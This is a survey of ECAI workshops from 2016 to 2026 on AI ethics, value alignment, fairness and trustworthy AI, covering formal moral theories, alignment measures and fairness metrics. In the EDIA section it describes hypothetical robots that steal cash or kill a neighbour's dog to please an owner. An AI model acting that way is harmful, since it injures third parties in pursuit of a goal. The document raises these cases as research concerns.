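# Workshops on safety, value alignment and trustworthy AI at the European Conference on AI (ECAI), 2016–2026

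## ECAI and its workshops on ethics, values and trust

The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) is the main conference of EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its workshops take place in the days before the main programme, last between half a day and two days, and have their own organisers, reviewers and, often, proceedings. Since 2016, some of these workshops have addressed how AI systems can respect human values and deserve people's trust. Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues gave the reason in *Preface*, the introduction to the papers of one such workshop in 2016: as software agents gain autonomy, their operators supervise them less, while the agents' decisions reach further.

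Four terms recur below. A value is a general, abstract principle, such as fairness or security, by which people judge actions and rules. A norm is a written or unwritten rule or expectation that limits or directs behaviour. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour, or the norms that govern it, serve given human values. In European usage, trustworthy AI is AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. This definition comes from the 2019 guidelines of an expert group that the European Commission convened in 2018. Workshop organisers have drawn on the group's work, for example in VECOMP 2024's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)*.

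For a household robot, for example, privacy is a value, "do not record visitors" is a norm that serves it, and the robot is aligned with privacy to the extent that it behaves accordingly. Its trustworthiness also depends on other things, including whether it obeys the law and keeps working when conditions change.

### The association and the conference

EurAI is a non-profit association under Belgian law. It began in July 1982 as the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2015, according to EurAI's *About*. Its members are scientific societies, each with at least 25 people active in AI. Most are national bodies, such as AEPIA in Spain and AIxIA in Italy.

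The conference is older than EurAI. The association's *History of ECAI* traces the numbering back to a meeting in Brighton in 1974, although the name ECAI first appeared at Orsay in 1982. The conference took place every two years until 2022 and has been annual since 2023, so there are eight editions from 2016 to 2026. Three of them (2018, 2022 and 2026) were joint meetings with IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, so their workshops drew on a community beyond Europe.

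### How a workshop comes about

A few researchers propose a workshop, and the conference's workshop committee decides whether to accept it. ECAI 2024's *Call for Workshop Proposals* required a single document with the topic, the format, a paragraph on each organiser, the likely audience, the expected number of papers and a list of possible reviewers. For IJCAI-ECAI 2026 in Bremen, the committee weighed the interest of the topic for the expected audience, the quality of the proposal, the organisers' experience, attendance at earlier editions and the balance of topics across the programme. It could also ask rival groups to merge. The committee selects workshops before any papers are submitted, so it does not assess the papers' soundness.

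The organisers then set up a website, issue a call for papers, arrange the reviewing and publish a programme. The conference supplies the room and can cancel a workshop that attracts too few people; in 2024 the target was at least ten registered participants. Proceedings are optional. The arrangement has hardly changed over the decade. Dignum (2015), in *Call for workshop proposals at ECAI2016*, also left the reviewing and the decision about proceedings to the organisers.

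Many workshop papers go to CEUR-WS, a free website for workshop proceedings, and others appear in Springer books, but some workshops publish nothing. *Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents* (Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues, 2016) appeared on CEUR-WS five days before the workshop met. Among the Springer books, *Artificial Intelligence. ECAI 2023 International Workshops* (Nowaczyk, Biecek and colleagues, 2024) collects papers from eight workshops. *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out five months after its workshop. Its 16 papers are revised, so they may differ from the versions presented there.

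### What acceptance means

Acceptance at a workshop means that reviewers found a paper relevant and good enough to discuss. It is weak evidence that the results are correct, and readers can infer little from it about how the paper compares with others. Bonnet and colleagues accepted nine of the ten papers they received for the 2016 workshop on ethics in the design of intelligent agents (EDIA), so there was almost no selection. The reviewing may well have been careful, since three or four people reviewed each paper.

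EDIA 2016 took suitable papers that the main conference had rejected, along with their reviews, and automatically accepted the long versions of papers that the main conference had accepted only in short form. By 2024, workshop organisers had the official option of accepting a rejected conference paper based solely on its conference reviews. AISafety 2022, a workshop on AI safety in Vienna, also welcomed rejected papers and used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. The IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI, held in Bremen in 2026, accepted one-page abstracts as well as work already published elsewhere, which it judged by relevance to the theme.

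A low bar for acceptance suits a meeting meant for discussion, and it lets people present unfinished ideas. Readers should therefore judge a paper by its argument or experiment, and give little weight to its place in the programme or a well-known publisher's name on the cover.

### The editions from 2016 to 2026

The 2016 conference met in The Hague under the theme "AI for human values". EDIA fitted the theme closely. Its organisers asked which norms, organisations and logical frameworks could keep autonomous agents' behaviour moral, and what it means to design such agents responsibly. Participants in a separate workshop on the evaluation of general-purpose AI (EGPAI) discussed whether existing tasks and benchmarks could serve as a general basis for comparing AI systems, according to *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017).

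The workshops at the 2018 edition in Stockholm are the hardest to attribute to ECAI, because ECAI and IJCAI shared a single workshop programme with ICML, a machine-learning conference, and AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. IJCAI-ECAI 2018's *Joint IJCAI/ECAI/AAMAS/ICML Workshops* announced the programme for 13 to 15 July. IJCAI-ECAI 2018's *Workshops* lists 65 numbered entries without assigning them to particular conferences. They include the fifth workshop in the series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML), a workshop on trust, one on deep learning for safety-critical engineering systems, and one on evaluating generality and progress in AI (AEGAP).

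ECAI 2020, planned for Santiago de Compostela, took place online during the pandemic and drew more than 5,000 attendees, according to ECAI 2023's *Next ECAI conferences*. Its 31 listed workshops included TAILOR, on the foundations of trustworthy AI, and NeHuAI, on human-centred AI, as well as workshops on deceptive AI, privacy and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail). Two of the five organisers of a workshop on evaluating progress in AI came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

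In 2022 ECAI and IJCAI met together again, in Vienna. The conference's *IJCAI ECAI Online Brochure* (2022) gives a total of 32 workshops, while its *Accepted Workshops* lists 33. Safety had a larger place than before. AISafety's organisers wanted to connect the engineering of present-day systems with research on much more capable future ones. Another workshop dealt with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to address the damage an agent may do while learning by trial and error.

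The workshops on value engineering (VALE) and on fairness and bias (AEQUITAS) both first met in Kraków in 2023. ECAI 2023 also included VeriLearn, on verifying systems that learn, and RAAIT, whose organisers complained that research on responsible AI often ignores the difficulties of applying it in practice. In Santiago in 2024, VALE became one track of a larger workshop, VECOMP, which combined it with research on making AI comply with legal and ethical norms. ECAI 2024's *Workshops* also lists two new workshops, SC4AI'24e, which applied social choice (the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision) to AI ethics and safety, and AIEB, on AI ethics and behaviour.

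The ECAI 2025 programme in Bologna does not include VALE. It lists AEQUITAS, the new TRUST-AI, and CLEAR-AI, a workshop on transparency. TAIG is a borderline case. Borghesi (2025), in *2025 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance (TAIG)*, announced it as part of ECAI 2025, and an organiser of the conference helped to run it. But the official list does not include it, registration was separate and free, and the programme consisted of invited talks and panels. It is better described as a meeting held alongside ECAI, so the table and counts below exclude it.

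The 2026 conference in Bremen was the 29th ECAI and the 35th IJCAI, according to EurAI's *ECAI Conferences*. VALE returned, and TRUST-AI grew from half a day to two days and, according to TRUST-AI 2026, received 45 submissions. A new workshop, Safe Physical AI, covered robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The philosophical question was still being discussed at the conference, where Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg gave an invited talk on the epistemology and ethics of trustworthy AI, according to a participant's post collected in Smith (2026), *#IJCAI-ECAI 2026*.

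The table lists the workshops most relevant to the subject. Most of the dashes appear because the official lists for 2018, 2023 and 2026 omit organisers' names and none of the lists gives details of where papers were published.

| Workshop | Year | Organisers | Theme | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDIA | 2016 | Grégory Bonnet, Maaike Harbers, Koen Hindriks, Michael Katell, Catherine Tessier | Ethics in the design of intelligent agents | CEUR |
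| EGPAI | 2016 | – | Evaluating general-purpose AI | – |
| FAT/ML | 2018 | – | Fairness, accountability and transparency | – |
| TRUST | 2018 | – | Trust | – |
| DISE1 | 2018 | – | Deep learning in safety-critical engineering | – |
| AEGAP | 2018 | – | Evaluating generality, autonomy and progress | – |
| TAILOR | 2020 | Fredrik Heintz | Foundations of trustworthy AI | – |
| NeHuAI | 2020 | Alessandro Saffiotti, Luciano Serafini, Paul Lukowicz | Human-centred AI | – |
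| Evaluating Progress in AI | 2020 | Fernando Martínez-Plumed and four others | Measuring AI progress | – |
| AISafety | 2022 | Gabriel Pedroza and seven others | Safety of present and future AI | CEUR |
| Safe RL | 2022 | David Bossens, Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem, Stephen Giguere | Safe reinforcement learning | – |
| Evaluation Beyond Metrics | 2022 | José Hernández-Orallo and eight others | Measuring abilities of AI systems | – |
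| VALE | 2023, 2026 | Katarzyna Budzynska, Nardine Osman, Luc Steels (2023) | Value engineering | Springer (2023) |
| AEQUITAS | 2023–2025 | Roberta Calegari, Virginia Dignum, with Barry O'Sullivan (2024) and Payal Arora (2025) | Fairness and bias | – |
| RAAIT | 2023 | – | Responsible AI in practice | Springer |
| VeriLearn | 2023 | – | Verifying learning systems | – |
| VECOMP | 2024 | Nardine Osman, Luc Steels, Ken Satoh, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Gauvain Bourgne, Adrian Paschke | Value engineering (VALE track) and compliance (AICOM track) | Springer for VALE; separate proceedings for AICOM |
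| SC4AI'24e | 2024 | Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig, Wesley Holliday | Social choice for AI ethics and safety | – |
| AIEB | 2024 | Marija Slavkovik and four others | AI ethics through a behavioural lens | – |
| TRUST-AI | 2025, 2026 | Asbjørn Følstad and seven others (2025) | Trustworthy AI | CEUR planned (2026) |
| CLEAR-AI | 2025, 2026 | Themis Dimitra Xanthopoulou and five others (2025) | Engineering and evaluating transparency | Journal section open to submissions after the 2025 meeting |
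| Safe Physical AI | 2026 | Benjamin Alt, Nico Hochgeschwender, Benjamin Paaßen, Karinne Ramirez Amaro, Alex Robey, Nathan Wood | Safety of robots and other embodied AI | – |

Many of these workshops drew on a fairly small community, and the same people recur across them. Ganascia and Bourgne, who helped to organise VECOMP in 2024, had reviewed for EDIA eight years earlier. Hernández-Orallo co-organised AISafety and the evaluation workshops of 2020 and 2022. Dignum, who circulated the call for workshops in The Hague, later helped to run AEQUITAS.

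### How large a share of the programme

This community's share of ECAI's workshop programme depends on which workshops are counted. A workshop is counted here if its title on the official list refers to ethics, values, fairness, trust or responsible AI. Only titles are used because the lists for 2024 and 2025 contain no descriptions.

| Year | Workshops listed | Counted | Share | Which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
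| 2023 | 21 | 5 | 24% | VALE, AEQUITAS, RAAIT, EGAI (ethics of AI in games), TACTFUL (trustworthy AI for traffic control) |
| 2024 | 36 | 5 | 14% | VECOMP, AEQUITAS, SC4AI'24e, AIEB, TSDO (trustworthy decision-making and optimisation) |
| 2025 | 56 | 2 | 4% | AEQUITAS, TRUST-AI |

The rule handles borderline cases crudely. It includes TACTFUL, which was largely about driving algorithms and security holes, but excludes VeriLearn, whose description mentions both legal requirements and fairness. It also excludes CLEAR-AI. Adding VeriLearn and CLEAR-AI would give six workshops in 2023 and three in 2025, so the decline does not depend on excluding them.

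Researchers did not necessarily lose interest. Over the same three years, the number of workshops with explanation or explainable AI in the title rose from two to four to seven, and many people consider explanation part of what makes a system trustworthy. The numbers are also small enough that one absence, such as VALE's in 2025, makes a visible difference. The same rule includes four of the 39 workshops that IJCAI-ECAI 2026 in Bremen listed and did not cancel, excluding one on fair division, which is about sharing out goods. Four titles in Bremen contained "safe" or "safety", compared with none in Bologna.

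### Two answers

Participants in these workshops have taken two main approaches to making AI respect human values. One is to represent values and norms in the system so that it can reason about them when it decides what to do. This was the focus of much of EDIA and is the focus of VALE, whose organisers call such systems value-aware. The other is to set requirements, such as fairness, robustness or transparency, and then build the system and check it against them, whether or not it represents values internally. TAILOR, AEQUITAS and TRUST-AI mainly take the second approach.

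## Writing values and norms into the machine

The organisers of VALE 2023 argued that explicit values can guide software in the same way that values guide human moral judgement. A system that holds a representation of fairness can compare possible actions by how fair their results are, and can explain its choice. In *Values, Norms and AI*, the opening chapter of the workshop's proceedings, Steels (2024) gives the example of a user who asks why a social media platform has blocked him. The platform could tell him which community rule he broke and which value the rule reflects.

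Explicit values should also be easier to correct. Steels complains that the norms behind current AI systems change at the whim of their owners, or without anyone noticing as developers train on more data. Once designers write a value down, users and regulators can read it, dispute it and demand a change, as they do with laws.

### Moral theories as procedures

Bonnet and colleagues divided the nine papers of EDIA 2016 into two sessions, with four papers on ethical issues and applications and five on ethical models of agents. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, which Catherine Tessier, one of the organisers, wrote with Bonnemains and Saurel, shows in detail what such a model requires. The three wanted a robot that shares control with a human operator to judge possible decisions and give reasons for its judgements.

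In their model, a state of the world is a list of facts, each with one of two opposed values, such as "five people alive" or "five people dead". A decision, which can be to do nothing, leads to an event that changes some of the facts. The agent labels the resulting facts positive or negative, and a procedure for each moral theory then classifies the decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

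The consequentialist procedure considers only results. It accepts a decision if its positive results and its negative results are each preferable to those of every alternative. If neither of two options is better on both counts, the verdict is undetermined. The deontological procedure ignores results and accepts any decision that is good or neutral in itself. The doctrine of double effect accepts a decision with harmful side effects if the decision is good or neutral in itself, the harm is neither the aim nor the means of achieving the good, and the harm is proportionate to the good.

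Bonnemains and colleagues applied the procedures to two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge case, the agent can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
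| Switch case: divert the trolley | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Switch case: do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Bridge case: push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Bridge case: do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The consequentialist verdicts are the same in the switch and bridge cases, because each time one person dies and five are saved. Double effect distinguishes the cases because the man's death on the bridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the one person's death at the switch is not. But under double effect both options on the bridge are unacceptable, since inaction counts as a decision in the model and five deaths are out of proportion to the one life it saves. A robot that relied on this doctrine alone would therefore have no permissible choice. Bonnemains and colleagues concluded that no single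 theory is enough for a robot, and left open how to combine conflicting verdicts.

Formalisation also exposed an ambiguity in "proportionate" that a programmer has to resolve but a philosopher writing in prose may never notice. Suppose Sam steals a sweet, then feels guilty and gets punished. He thinks the sweet was worth the guilt but not the punishment. The theft fails the test if every harm must be proportionate to some benefit, but passes if every benefit only needs some harm proportionate to it.

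The model's weakness is its inputs. Bonnemains and colleagues stipulated that pushing the man is bad and did not explain how an agent should arrive at such classifications or at its preferences between outcomes. They also assumed that the agent knows every effect of every decision for certain. The procedures therefore work out what follows from moral judgements that people have already made. They can still help explain decisions, since an operator can trace each verdict to the rule and premise behind it.

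In *What if*, another EDIA paper, Rolf and Crook doubted that designers could write adequate rules in advance. They considered robots that create goals nobody programmed. A household robot sent to fetch cash from a bank machine may have no concept of possession, because at home it can take any object its owner wants. If it cannot withdraw the money, it may treat theft as acceptable. Designers cannot foresee every such case, and the more rules they add, the harder it is to keep them consistent.

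Their alternative was a value system that develops through social contact. The robot rates states of the world by built-in drives, such as self-preservation, and by social drives, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance. People's reactions gradually shape the social drives. The robot's goal is the state it predicts will have the highest value, and it evaluates instructions the same way before accepting them. Designers still choose the drives, but the robot learns much of its morality from experience.

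Rolf and Crook did not build or test such a robot, or argue that anyone should. They also acknowledged that a robot learning ethics from the people around it can learn bad conduct too, as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments showed for humans. In one of their examples, a robot notices that a neighbour's barking dog annoys the robot's owner, and injures or kills the dog to please him.

### The VALE series

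Seven years later, the VALE workshops gave this line of research a regular meeting. The first took place on 30 September 2023, though Steels's chapter incorrectly gives the date as 30 October. The workshop's funders included VALAWAI, an EU project on value-aware AI. Steels and his co-organiser Nardine Osman both took part in the project, and VALE 2026 still lists it as a supporter.

The series has become annual, but the number of papers has barely changed. The proceedings contain 16 papers each for 2023 and 2024 and 15 for 2025, which the organisers chose from 19 submissions, according to *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. VALE 2024's *Program* (2024) lists only posters, while VALE 2025's *Program* (2025) lists both eight-minute talks and poster sessions. The 2025 workshop is missing from the conference's official list, but it met on 25 October as an affiliate of ECAI. Including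 it would raise that year's count of workshops on ethics, values and trust from two to three.

VALE 2023 grouped its papers into frameworks for norms and values, detecting moral values (including tests of language models), learning and engineering policies, and implementing norms. The applications ranged from hiring and school places to taxi scheduling and military devices. Five of the 16 papers had Joaquín Arias, Holger Billhardt or Sascha Ossowski as an author. VALE 2026's *Call for papers* (2026) widened the subject to generative and physical AI, participatory design and how people perceive value-aligned systems.

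Steels's chapter supplied a common vocabulary for this work. He arranged norms, values and outcomes in a triangle, with each influencing the other two. Values shape norms, which reflect them, and both affect outcomes, meaning the effects of what a system does or what people do with it. An outcome can be aligned with a value, a norm, or both. For instance, YouTube's rules forbid recommending pornography to children. This norm reflects the value of protecting children, but Steels observed that the platform had not managed to enforce it, so the outcomes were aligned with neither the norm nor the value.

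He also distinguished awareness from alignment. A driver who knows that a red light means stop, but drives through because the road is empty, is aware of the norm but not aligned with it. Conversely, a lift that cannot move while its doors are open serves safety without representing it. Awareness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour. An explicit representation may make a system easier to question and correct, but researchers have to show separately that it improves the system's behaviour, which requires a measure of alignment.

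### How far a norm serves a value

Many VALE authors build on a measure developed at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona before the workshops began. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) models the world as a set of states with transitions between them. It expresses a value as a preference, using a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse one state is than another for a particular agent, judged by that value. A norm changes the results of actions. For example, under a 20% income tax, a salary payment adds only 80% of the salary to a person's money.

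The alignment of norm n with value v is then the average preference over all the transitions that are possible under the norm:

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf_v(s, s′) over every transition on every path) ÷ (total number of transitions on those paths)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a transition, Prf_v(s, s′) is the preference for s′ over s, and a path is a sequence of transitions. If the preference is the change in some measure of the value, alignment is the average change per transition. The norm serves the value if the result is positive and works against it if the result is negative. Sierra and colleagues proposed taking a random sample of paths when there are too many to check.

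Suppose three people have incomes of 2, 4 and 6, and a redistribution rule changes these to 3, 4 and 5. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income, falls from 0.22 to 0.11. Equality, taken as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rises from 0.78 to 0.89. Because there is only one transition, the rule's alignment with equality is this increase, +0.11.

A second value can give the opposite result. Suppose this value is that people should keep what they earn, measured by the share of total income that stays with whoever earned it. The rule moves one unit out of 12, so this share falls from 1 to 0.92 and the rule scores −0.08. The plain average of the two scores is only +0.01, and it turns negative once the second value carries more than four-sevenths of the weight. Sierra and colleagues offered averaging as one simple way to combine values but did not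 commit to it, and the formula does not determine how much each value should count.

Equal weighting also has a less obvious weakness. When preferences are differences in a single measure, the changes along a path add up to the difference between its start and its end, and the intermediate values cancel out. Suppose three incomes go from 2, 4 and 6 to 0, 0 and 12, and then to 3, 4 and 5. Equality falls by 0.44 and then rises by 0.56, an average gain of 0.06 per transition. A smooth two-step path between the same start and end gets the same score, though nobody loses their whole income. Sierra and colleagues called equal weighting an initial proposal and suggested that later versions could account for fluctuations, how likely each path is, or states that matter more than others.

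Alignment also depends on whose preferences go into the formula. In the same illustration, if each person judges security by their own share of total income, the rule scores +0.08 for the poorest person, zero for the middle one and −0.08 for the richest. The group average is zero, which hides the disagreement.

Nieves Montes, Osman and Carles Sierra addressed this dependence at VALE 2023 in *Perspective-Dependent Value Alignment of Norms*. Steels, who took his definitions of values and norms from the paper, described it as a framework that takes the perspective of others into account. Montes's doctoral thesis, *Value engineering for autonomous agents*, gives the reasoning behind this approach. Values have a strong social side, so an agent should be able to reason about the values of others in its community as well as its own. To do this, it needs theory of mind, the ability to interpret others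 in terms of their mental states.

### Acting on a written value

A measure of alignment can also serve as a target for machine learning. The VALE 2023 paper *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) uses one this way in a simulated drought, where a tanker truck carries water from a reservoir to four villages with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants. The value is equity, again measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, here of the water available to each person. The score of a path is the average equity along it, so a period of low equity lowers the score even if the villages later recover.

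The simplest policy always takes the action that leads to the most equal next state. This is easy to justify to a regulator, but it is short-sighted. In the test, average equity was 0.71. The truck never visited the smallest village, because a delivery there would briefly give its few inhabitants far more than everyone else.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule. Their first algorithm may choose any action whose immediate equity is within 0.1 of the best available, and it learns by trial and error which of these actions gives the best long-term results. Their second algorithm adds a penalty whenever equity falls below 0.7. Average equity rose to 0.84 with the first algorithm and 0.81 with the second. Equity fell below 0.7 only once, with the first algorithm.

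From 1,000 random starting points, both algorithms scored about 0.82 and spent roughly 5.6% of their steps below the limit. A policy trained without the 0.1 restriction did better, scoring 0.86 with 3.65% of steps below the limit. The penalty helped only when the researchers tightened the restriction to 0.01 without retraining. The second algorithm then scored 0.84 with 3.56% of steps in violation, while the two policies without a penalty scored below 0.81 with at least 18% in violation. This is good evidence that the penalty helps when conditions become stricter, but it comes from one map and one simulator.

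A more basic problem is that a plan can score high on equity while leaving a whole village without water. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wanted to exclude plans that leave people without enough water for basic needs, but the smallest village has only about 1% of the population. If it had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.01 and equity about 0.99, far above the limit. The second algorithm did bring water to all four villages in the main test, but the limit does not guarantee this. A minimum amount per person would express the value better. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and Fernández later turned to inferring values from human demonstrations.

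The water study deals with a single value, but a VALE paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, addresses conflicts between values. They computed protocols for firefighters using two values: professionalism, which favours following the organisation's rules, and proximity, which favours quick help for the community. A protocol specifies how strongly each action is recommended in each situation. Its alignment with a value is again an average, but one that gives more weight to likely paths and early steps, which makes it somewhat less crude than the 2021 formula.

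Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also avoided fixing the weights of the two values in advance. They proved that, under standard assumptions, searching for good protocols is equivalent to reinforcement learning with several separate rewards. An existing algorithm can find every Pareto-optimal protocol, meaning one that no other protocol beats on one value without doing worse on the other. In a simulated fire with 400 possible states and five actions, the algorithm found 50 such protocols, from which the organisation's decision-makers would choose one.

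As a demonstration, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues picked the protocol with the highest proximity score, 0.74, which scored 0.48 for professionalism. Its first action is to evacuate an occupant at once, with poor visibility and the equipment not ready, which injures the firefighter under the rules of the simulation. A manager who compared only the two scores would not see this injury, because neither value's scoring counts an injury as a loss in itself unless it incapacitates the firefighter. The researchers wrote these scoring rules themselves and left the study of real organisations' protocols to future work.

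### The danger of frozen values

Both studies depend on numbers that a few specialists chose, which is close to what worried Steels in his chapter arguing for explicit values. He thought the biggest danger might be more technocratic control, with technical experts settling questions that belong to society. He also feared that values that once made sense for a community would remain in code after conditions had changed. Parliaments deliberately leave laws somewhat vague so that courts can adapt them and deal with unusual cases, whereas an equity limit of 0.7 leaves no room for interpretation.

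Supporters can reply that every AI system embodies some values, and that people can at least inspect and revise the explicit ones. Steels agreed that explicit representation was a step in the right direction. But this reply answers the criticism only if somebody has the authority and means to revise the values and the people affected have a say. Steels advised against rushing value-aware AI into real-world use until researchers find ways to keep it flexible and to respect privacy and self-determination.

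Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues observe that a community's norms stop matching its members' values as people join, leave or change their minds. They want systematic methods to detect and correct the mismatch, partly by refining the norms and partly by influencing the members' values. Refining the norms would address the fear that values will be frozen, but a system that adjusts people's values to fit its norms would exercise the kind of control that Steels warned about.

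## Making systems meet requirements for trustworthy AI

People ride the lift in Steels's example without worrying, though it has no concept of safety. An inspector has tested it against a published standard, and its owner is accountable if it fails. Supporters of requirements want outsiders to check AI in much the same way.

This approach works even for neural networks, where nobody can find a written value and edit it. It also keeps responsibility with people, because the company that built or used a failing system has to fix or withdraw it. Steels doubted that regulation alone would be enough, but value-aware systems need outside checks too. In the drought simulation, the simplest policy followed an explicit measure of equity yet never sent the truck to the smallest village, which the researchers discovered by looking at its route.

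### The seven requirements

Several ECAI workshops start from the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which list seven requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks for, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can question, influence and overrule the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system works reliably and withstands errors and attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data are protected and data quality is controlled |
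| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Effects on society and nature count, as well as effects on users |
| Accountability | Somebody can audit the system and answer for harm |

ECAI's *1st International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI* (NeHuAI, 2020) compared popular AI methods with this list and concluded that many fall short. Its main example was deep learning, whose results are hard to explain, which is a problem for transparency and accountability. Robustness is also a problem because in most cases nobody can formally verify that a deep learning system is correct or establish where it stops working. People also lack ways to jointly influence or question its decisions, which makes oversight difficult.

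Each shortfall became a research question, and the workshop as a whole was about the scientific and technical gaps that researchers must fill before AI can meet the guidelines. One paper in ECAI's programme for the day covered how to choose the right level of explanation for a situation, and another covered the use of software engineering tools to assess trustworthy AI.

The requirements set goals but no thresholds, so an engineer still has to turn "fairness" into a constraint a computer can enforce. Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020) presented a general technique for this at NeHuAI in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*. Earlier methods built the constraint into the training procedure, changed the model's design or corrected its output afterwards. The new technique alternates between two steps. In the "master" step, a constraint solver (a program that searches for solutions within stated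 limits) enforces the requirement. In the "learner" step, an ordinary machine-learning method trains the model. Designers can therefore use any supervised learning method and draw on decades of work on solvers. However, the trained model meets the constraint only approximately, which may not satisfy a regulator who sets a strict limit.

### Learning, optimisation and reasoning

Milano was also one of the twelve organisers of TAILOR, and her paper fits well with its aim of combining learning from data, optimisation (finding the best option within given limits) and reasoning from explicit knowledge. TAILOR (2020) describes all three abilities as essential to trustworthy AI. Learned models cope well with messy data but rarely come with guarantees, which solvers and logical reasoners can provide only if somebody has described the problem precisely.

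The programme had five themes:

- trustworthy AI itself
- paradigms for combining the three abilities
- deciding and learning how to act
- reasoning and learning in social settings
- AutoAI, which automates the building of AI systems

*Trustworthy AI* (Heintz, Milano and O'Sullivan, 2021) contains 11 full papers, 6 short papers and 6 position papers from the TAILOR workshop, chosen from 52 submissions. The workshop's slides list 49 submissions and 36 accepted presentations, so the book leaves out about a third of the presentations. The workshop also launched a research network with 54 partners and a budget of €12 million. The network's funding had started three days earlier, and the last session was about its future.

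### Fairness as a number

AEQUITAS concentrates on fairness, one of the seven requirements. Its first edition had 12 papers, and its second accepted 17 of 35 submissions (Calegari, Dignum and O'Sullivan, 2024, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI*). One of the 17, *Enforcing Fairness via Constraint Injection with FaUCI*, by Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues, including Calegari, deals with three common measures of fairness between groups. These measures are easiest to explain using the example of a bank that approves or refuses loans.

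Demographic parity compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate:

DP = sum over all groups of |approval rate in the group − overall approval rate|

Demographic parity is measured as the difference between two groups' approval rates, and a common requirement is that it stay below 0.01. Disparate impact is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, and people commonly accept values above 0.8. Equalised odds is measured like demographic parity, but separately for applicants who would repay and those who would not, and these differences should also be close to zero.

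Suppose two banks each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At bank A, 60 of the men and 49 of the women would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. At bank B, 50 men and 50 women would repay. The model approves exactly the 50 men who would repay, but it chooses 50 women effectively at random, and half of them would not repay.

| | Demographic parity | Disparate impact | Equalised odds |
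|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.11 (fails) | 0.82 (passes) | 0 (passes) |
| Bank B | 0 (passes) | 1 (passes) | 1 (fails) |

Bank B passes two of the three tests even though it refuses half the women who would have repaid. Bank A makes no mistakes but fails demographic parity. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict between the measures. If two groups repay at different rates, a model can exactly satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only if it approves people who would repay as often as people who would not, which makes it useless to the bank. Somebody has to choose the measure, because a requirement for "fairness" does not specify one.

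FaUCI, the method that Magnini and colleagues proposed, leaves this choice to the user. During training, a neural network normally adjusts itself to reduce its prediction error. FaUCI makes it reduce a sum instead:

loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

The unfairness term can be any of the three measures, and λ sets its weight relative to accuracy. The program estimates unfairness from one batch of training examples at a time, so larger batches give better estimates but slow training.

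Earlier methods mostly handled attributes with two values. Magnini and colleagues extended the measures to attributes with many values, such as ethnicity, and to continuous ones, such as age. They also gave each group a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Suppose a bank approves half of its 950 majority applicants and none of its 50 minority applicants. The weighted version of demographic parity is 0.05 if the weights follow group size and 0.25 if they are equal. The first figure is lower because the minority group has little weight in it, as the smallest village did in the Gini coefficient.

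On a real-world dataset, FaUCI improved fairness while preserving accuracy better than existing methods of the same kind, though one dataset is little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Because a penalty only discourages unfairness, developers still have to check whether the finished model meets the required threshold.

Many people at AEQUITAS were uneasy about reducing fairness to such numbers. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) observed that most research concentrates on metrics and overlooks the wider social and legal side. According to the preface to the 2023 proceedings, an invited speaker questioned whether mathematics alone could define fairness. The editors of the proceedings called fairness a continuous search. The 2024 organisers acknowledged that the field still lacked a full understanding of how to interpret bias and discrimination in AI (AEQUITAS, 2024).

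In a 2024 talk summarised in AEQUITAS's *Invited Talks*, Diletta Huyskes described the case of Sara, an unemployed single mother and migrant who becomes a suspect because a government's model adds up these characteristics into a high risk score. Huyskes objects to treating a person as a potential criminal because she resembles people accused before her. A developer could equalise the model's error rates between groups without addressing this objection.

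### Compliance with legal and ethical norms

Laws and professional codes offer requirements that an authority has already approved. AICOM, the compliance track of VECOMP 2024, covered mechanisms for making AI follow them. In their call for papers, the VECOMP organisers asked for software that can reason about values and norms, put values into practice through norms, and keep behaviour in line with both.

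AICOM shows that the two approaches can overlap. A household robot might check the norm "do not record visitors" before it acts, as a value-aware system would. Alternatively, a separate program might search the robot's logs for forbidden recordings, so the robot itself would not need to represent the norm. An outsider can audit the second arrangement more easily, but it detects a recording only after the robot has made it.

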